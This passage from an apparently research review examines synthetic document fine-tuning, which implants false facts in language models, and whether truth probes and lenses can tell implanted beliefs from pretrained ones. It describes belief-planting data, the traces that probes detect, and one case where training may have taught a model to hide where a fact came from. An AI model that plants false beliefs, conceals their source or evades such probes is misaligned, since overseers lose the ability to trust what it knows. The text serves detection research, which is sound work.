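The 70 pretrained relations give a baseline for roughly how much generalization to expect at a given level of probe accuracy. If the implanted relation generalizes badly and the probe also reads it badly, it behaves like an inert pretrained relation, and more varied documents might help. If it generalizes badly but the probe reads it well, linear readability isn't the problem, and something more specific to implanted facts may be. Neither result would show that adding the relation late caused the poor generalization unless the matched control did better.

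### How far small models speak for large ones

Most of the causal evidence here comes from very small models. The networks in the city experiments have six layers and fewer than two million parameters, and were trained only on geometry. The experiments show that a pretrained fact can be unusable and that a fact added late can join an existing map, but not how often either happens in a large language model.

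The results on biographies may transfer only in part. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, taught invented facts to eight pretrained language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The text was as repetitive as possible: each fact was a name, a meaningless token and another name, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes, one of the smaller models correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions and prompts about these facts. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass on 50 facts per relation, using one meaningful wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Accuracy rose to 76%, including on facts not in this second round.

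More repetition in the first phase even helped. In a test on facts about authors, accuracy in new wordings was 35% when the model had first made three passes over the facts and 98% when it had made 20. By contrast, 1,350 exposures did not help with the biographies.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. The first is that the language models had already been trained on varied text about other people, which may have helped as the celebrities did. The second is that only one token separated the two names, so the models had no other facts to use as a shortcut. The second can't fully explain the difference, because birth dates came straight after the name in the biographies and the small model still got only 33% of them right. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving a large pretrained model biographies with four other facts between the name and the answer.

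The city experiments also have some support from language models. Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia, a family of small language models with several public pretraining runs that differ only in random seed. They taught the models invented facts about where people live and which country each city is in, then asked two-hop questions about people for whom the models had seen only the separate facts. In the 160-million-parameter model, copying a better model's activations raised accuracy from 22% to 40%, while pulling the activations towards the model's own earlier state gave only 26%. The effect also appeared at 410 million parameters, but both sizes required copying a late layer.

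The representations formed in pretraining affect how well small language models, too, combine new facts. The Pythia experiment didn't test the other main claims, that late training can't merge separate maps and that some tasks lead models to store new entities in hidden spaces.

Edits that contradict a model's existing knowledge may damage the geometry of its representations, even in large models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that editing facts in small transformers could distort or destroy the learned arrangement of entities, and that edits did more damage the more they changed the original structure. Edits to the order of the days of the week had similar effects in Llama and Mamba language models.

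The idea of hidden spaces could be tested at full scale in large language models, which also encode where real places are. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on documents about the same invented towns. The first copy's documents would give only each town's distance from real cities, while the second copy's would also give directions, borders and travel routes. A probe trained on real cities could then be used to locate the towns in both copies. If it failed only in the first, the difference would be due to the content of the documents, since both copies learned about the towns equally late.

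## Whether probes can tell implanted facts from genuine ones

The most thorough comparison of implanted and genuine facts using probes on full-sized language models is by Slocum and colleagues. They treat a fact as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it internally as it does true statements. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) did well on all three criteria for many of the more plausible facts. However, most of the tests implanted only false facts, so a difference from genuine knowledge could arise because the facts were false rather than because the model learned them late.

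### Four classes of false fact

The team implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate model for each fact, and grouped the facts by plausibility. Two of the groups depend on the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends.

| Class | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
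| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariffs before they took effect | Nothing in the training text |

They compared three ways of implanting each fact: a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation), AlphaEdit (which edits the weights directly), and SDF. They chose the most effective system prompt from 20 candidates.

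### Using the fact

Three tests measured how widely a model applied an implanted fact. For example, to test the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the team asked the model to write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries (causal implications), and roughly calculate the cost of maintaining bakery equipment from a chain of assumptions (a Fermi estimate). Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the team discarded ambiguous responses.

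Prompting and SDF both made models apply the false facts widely, though models applied egregious ones less in downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The facts from after the cutoff are less informative here, because the unedited model often favored the false version too. The team had chosen surprising real events, so it seemed more likely that they hadn't happened.

A model can score highly without inferring anything. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When the team asked for an estimate of tuition revenue from graduate programmes in finance and psychology, the SDF model cited a fictional hedge fund that had used this theory to improve its predictions by 23%. That figure came from the description of the fictional world on which the training documents were based.

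The SDF models also gave the implanted answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English. This result is harder to explain by memorized wording.

### Defending the fact

To test robustness, the team told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models mostly kept their SDF beliefs, except for some of the egregious ones, while prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact.

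Longer reasoning made little difference. The team implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

These results show that SDF works better than prompting, but they don't show how well a pretrained belief would hold up under the same pressure. Another test made that comparison. The team simulated a web search that returned a detailed account of the true version, and belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. They then gave the original model, before fine-tuning, a search result supporting the false version, and for most classes of fact it abandoned its pretrained belief about as readily. Giving way to an authoritative document is therefore weak evidence of fine-tuning, with a likelihood ratio near 1.

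### The standard truth probe

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression on activations from layer 35 of the edited Llama model, taken at the last token of an answer. The training set was 200 true and false answers to questions about the category of a real-world entity, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or an artist. None of these questions concerned the implanted facts.

They then gave the probe two answers to each question about an implanted fact. If $I$ is the implanted answer and $O$ the original one, the model counted as believing the implanted fact only if

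$$p_{\text{true}}(I)>0.5\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{true}}(O)<0.5$$

A probe that guessed independently on each answer would meet this condition 25% of the time. With SDF, the probe met it at a high rate for most facts outside the egregious class. So the models represented the implanted answer more like a true statement and the real answer more like a false one.

Prompting had much the same effect on the probe as SDF, even though prompted models often dropped the fact when challenged. Text in the prompt can therefore change the probe's output without any change to the weights, which makes the probe a poor test of how a fact is stored. The two methods differed more when the team told the models to scrutinize their beliefs before applying the probe, which lowered scores more for prompted models than for SDF models.

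The probe also reads the activation at the end of an answer, where the model may represent whether it would have given that answer itself. If so, the probe partly repeats the behavioural tests. The probe gave less clear results on answers written as ordinary chat replies, and it often classified the false version as true even in the untouched model.

### The adversarial probe

A probe trained on ordinary facts could miss a difference that appears only in implanted ones. The team therefore also trained what they call an adversarial probe, with implanted facts in its training set. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 documents per fact, or about 800 million tokens in all at roughly 500 tokens per document. They added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, for a total of 60 topics.

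The team trained a probe on layer 15 activations to separate true statements from false ones on 59 topics, then tested it on the one left out. They repeated this with different topics held out. To succeed, the probe needed a single direction that separated true from false statements for both implanted and ordinary facts.

The training set includes true implants to stop the probe from labelling anything that resembles the synthetic documents as false. That shortcut could work if all the implanted facts were false, but it fails when half of them are true.

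The adversarial probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including most of those the standard probe had missed. It missed every implanted fact from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues take a high probe error rate as a sign that the model genuinely believes the implanted facts.

That reading is doubtful for the facts from after the cutoff. The model never learned how those events turned out, so it had no knowledge that could contradict the false version. The list of facts also describes one of the five, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, much as it really happened. This may be an error in the list, but if the model learned the true version, the probe correctly classified it as true.

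The facts from before the cutoff are a better test, because the training text may have included the true version. But the result, three out of five, comes from a small sample and has a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. A model with 8 billion parameters may also know little about some of these topics. For example, one of the false facts was that Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula, had died out in 2022.

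Slocum and colleagues call the implanted facts that escaped detection "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. This holds for one layer and for a single direction shared by all topics. A probe on another layer, or a non-linear probe, might still tell them apart.

### Falsehood and lateness are different questions

Both probes look for falsehood, whereas a signature of fine-tuning has to indicate that the model learned a fact late. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of belief:

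| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in pretraining | Covered by the 20 facts that the team did not implant | Missing |
| Implanted | Covered by 20 facts | Covered by 20 facts |

The probe's training set lacked falsehoods that the model had picked up from pretraining and believed, such as popular misconceptions. It included false statements about topics with no implanted facts, but the model had not learned to believe them.

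To test whether a probe can detect that a fact was learned late, an experimenter would train it to separate true implanted facts from true pretrained ones. The adversarial probe's training labels instead put both groups in the same class. Its success on true facts shows that one direction in the activations can be insensitive to when the model learned them. Another direction may still reveal the timing, as Krasheninnikov's experiments with batches of invented names suggest.

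A probe that detects falsehood can easily be mistaken for one that detects implanted facts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a probe flags 70% of implanted falsehoods and 5% of true statements, whether the model learned the true statements early or late. If every implanted fact is false, a flag is $0.70/0.05=14$ times as likely for an implanted fact as for a true pretrained one. The ratio falls to $0.375/0.05=7.5$ if half the implanted facts are true, and to 1 if all of them are. It changes only with the share of implanted facts that are false, because the probe does not detect when the model learned a fact.

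The study includes one indirect test, in which the team removed the true implants from the probe's training set so that the probe could use signs of synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood. The probe then got better at identifying false facts from before the cutoff, but it still mostly classified two of the five as true, along with all the facts from after the cutoff. The team concludes that SDF leaves detectable traces. The evidence is modest because the test covered so few facts, and it doesn't separate the effect of the documents' style from the effect of when the model read them.

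If the model already knew the true implanted facts before SDF, comparing them with ordinary pretrained facts would understate the effect of learning a fact late. The best choices would be true but obscure facts that the model couldn't state before SDF.

### What the adversarial probe was using

To see which features the adversarial probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues built a version whose direction is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They then compared it with each feature $\mathbf{d}_j$ from a sparse autoencoder:

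$$s_j=(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{true}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{false}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

A positive score means that the feature pushes the probe towards "true". They examined the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction.

Some of the features were ones a truth probe ought to find. One that fires on false claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, scored −0.36, and one for conspiracy theories scored −0.29. Other features had less to do with truth. One for hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, scored −0.26, one for being statistically normal scored +0.34, and one for cautious or traditional choices scored +0.31.

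The "normalness" features may reflect a quirk of the training documents. These documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, and asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. Implanting true facts as well doesn't necessarily remove this cue. If the model that wrote the documents described false facts as surprising more often than true ones, words for surprise would still predict which implanted facts were false. An experimenter could test this by equalizing the frequency of these words across the documents for true and false facts, then retraining the model and the probe.

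SDF models also mention their implanted fact too often, which could give a probe another cue. So a probe's ability to distinguish implanted facts from genuine ones doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. A probe might also be able to separate facts learned from newspapers from facts learned from textbooks, even if the model believes both.

In another experiment that supports this distinction, the team put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The original model could tell from the notice that the documents were false, but after training on them, it believed all but the egregious facts about as strongly as it did when trained without the notice.

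A better test of disbelief would change the model's activations. If removing the "hypothetical" feature made the model defend an implanted fact more firmly, the feature was probably contributing to doubt, but if only the probe's classification changed, the feature was probably a harmless trace of the documents. Smith and colleagues advise checking each fact separately, whatever the method, because success with one doesn't guarantee success with another. The large differences between classes of fact support this advice.

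### When implanted facts don't spread

Two other sets of results are less favourable to SDF. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training changed the sentiment of the model's answers to directly related questions, but didn't change its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on downstream tasks. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did affect the model's behaviour on a downstream task that measured gender bias.

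Differences in design may explain much of the contrast with Slocum's results. A model that writes code for a smart oven has to choose a temperature, so a belief about baking temperatures directly affects the output. Learning more about factory farming doesn't settle what a model should do, since that also depends on its values, so the model could fully accept the new information and still behave as before. Political conversations train it to express preferences in the same format people use to talk to it. To show that the facts failed to spread because the model learned them late, the study would need to compare them with pretrained facts that are just as loosely linked to the same tasks.

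For the other results, a researcher used truth probes to track related beliefs after implanting three egregiously false facts in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each fact, the researcher prepared 20 statements that should become more likely if the fact were true. For example, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. The table gives the change in the probe's estimate of the probability that these statements are true.

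| Implanted fact | 3B: the fact | 3B: related statements | 8B: the fact | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematical results vary by place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The clearest failure is in the larger model, where training implanted the baking fact but not its consequences. The dwarf planet fact is a weaker test, because the probe gave it probabilities of 0.94 and 0.85 before training. Beliefs seem to spread to their consequences better in the 3-billion-parameter model, but its probabilities for unrelated statements also changed.

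These results don't directly contradict the finding that Llama 70B uses implanted facts widely. A downstream task can require the implanted fact, while many of the related statements were only supposed to become somewhat more likely. The models were also much smaller than Llama 70B. And a model can work out consequences while writing a long answer, whereas the probe measures a statement that the model only reads.

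In the same experiments, the effects of training extended beyond the implanted facts. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about false facts reduced the average gap between the probe's probabilities for simple true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The falsehood of the documents may not be the cause. The gap was still 0.88 and 0.89 after training on two sets of ordinary dialogue, but it fell to 0.75 after training on mathematical problems, a larger drop than the baking documents produced. The experiments again lacked a control set of synthetic documents about true facts.

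### Facts that exist only in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) introduced a prompt-conditioned method that is a useful comparison because it produces belief-like behaviour without storing the particular fact in the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a tag. They then put a new fact in the tag and tested whether the model acted on it as its own knowledge.

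On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond 100. Using more than 100 documents per fact added little. This suggests that the model was learning a general skill of adopting whatever the tag contains.

The method came close to ordinary SDF on questions about causal implications and on Fermi estimates, except for facts from after the cutoff. It did worse under adversarial questioning and when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong. A model can therefore use a fact widely without storing it long-term, which means that wide use can't show that implanted knowledge resembles pretrained knowledge. Resistance to challenge separates the two methods better, but it hasn't been compared with resistance for pretrained facts either.

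Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, suggest that these measurements should be interpreted cautiously. The model acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Using reinforcement learning to discourage the 8-billion-parameter model from citing its prompt raised the belief rate, but it may have taught the model to hide the source of the fact without changing what it believed.

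Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It estimates how a middle layer's activations affect the final output and converts the result into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. The original model showed many more such words when it read a false fact. An SDF model did the same for false facts in general, but not for the one it had been trained on. The prompt-conditioned model treated a false fact in the tag much like a true one.

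This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, but training had also made these words less common for false statements outside the tag, so part of the change may be that the model became less sensitive to falsehood in general. The lens also can't show whether a fact was learned late, since a model could represent a fact as true and still store it differently from one learned in pretraining.

### The same facts through every test

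No published study appears to have run reversal, two-hop and probe tests on the same implanted facts. Two studies, one by Slocum and colleagues and one by Sutradhar and Roger, measured belief in several ways, but neither included a reversal test or a two-hop test without written reasoning. Their Fermi estimates take several steps, but the model can write them down. Shi combined two-hop questions with internal measurements on edited facts, and Coda-Forno and colleagues combined reversal with probes on new facts. Park used coordinate probes and several tasks on the same new cities, in a model that does not use ordinary language.

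Some of Slocum's existing models could be used for first tests. The documents about Fibonacci ratios credit the theory to a fictional researcher, Elena Marconi, in 2018. To test reversal, an experimenter could ask who discovered the effect, then ask what Marconi discovered. For a two-hop test, the experimenter could ask which country won the men's football World Cup in the year of the discovery, and require the model to answer at once, without writing down "2018". The documents should not mention the World Cup. Counting how often they put Marconi before the theory and how often after it would show whether the reversal test was fair.

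The full experiment would implant true and false facts that the model didn't know, and match them with pretrained facts of both kinds. It would then test, fact by fact, whether a probe for lateness predicts reversal or two-hop failures better than exposure and plausibility do. Forty facts would be too few, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. With 200 facts, the threshold falls to about 0.14.
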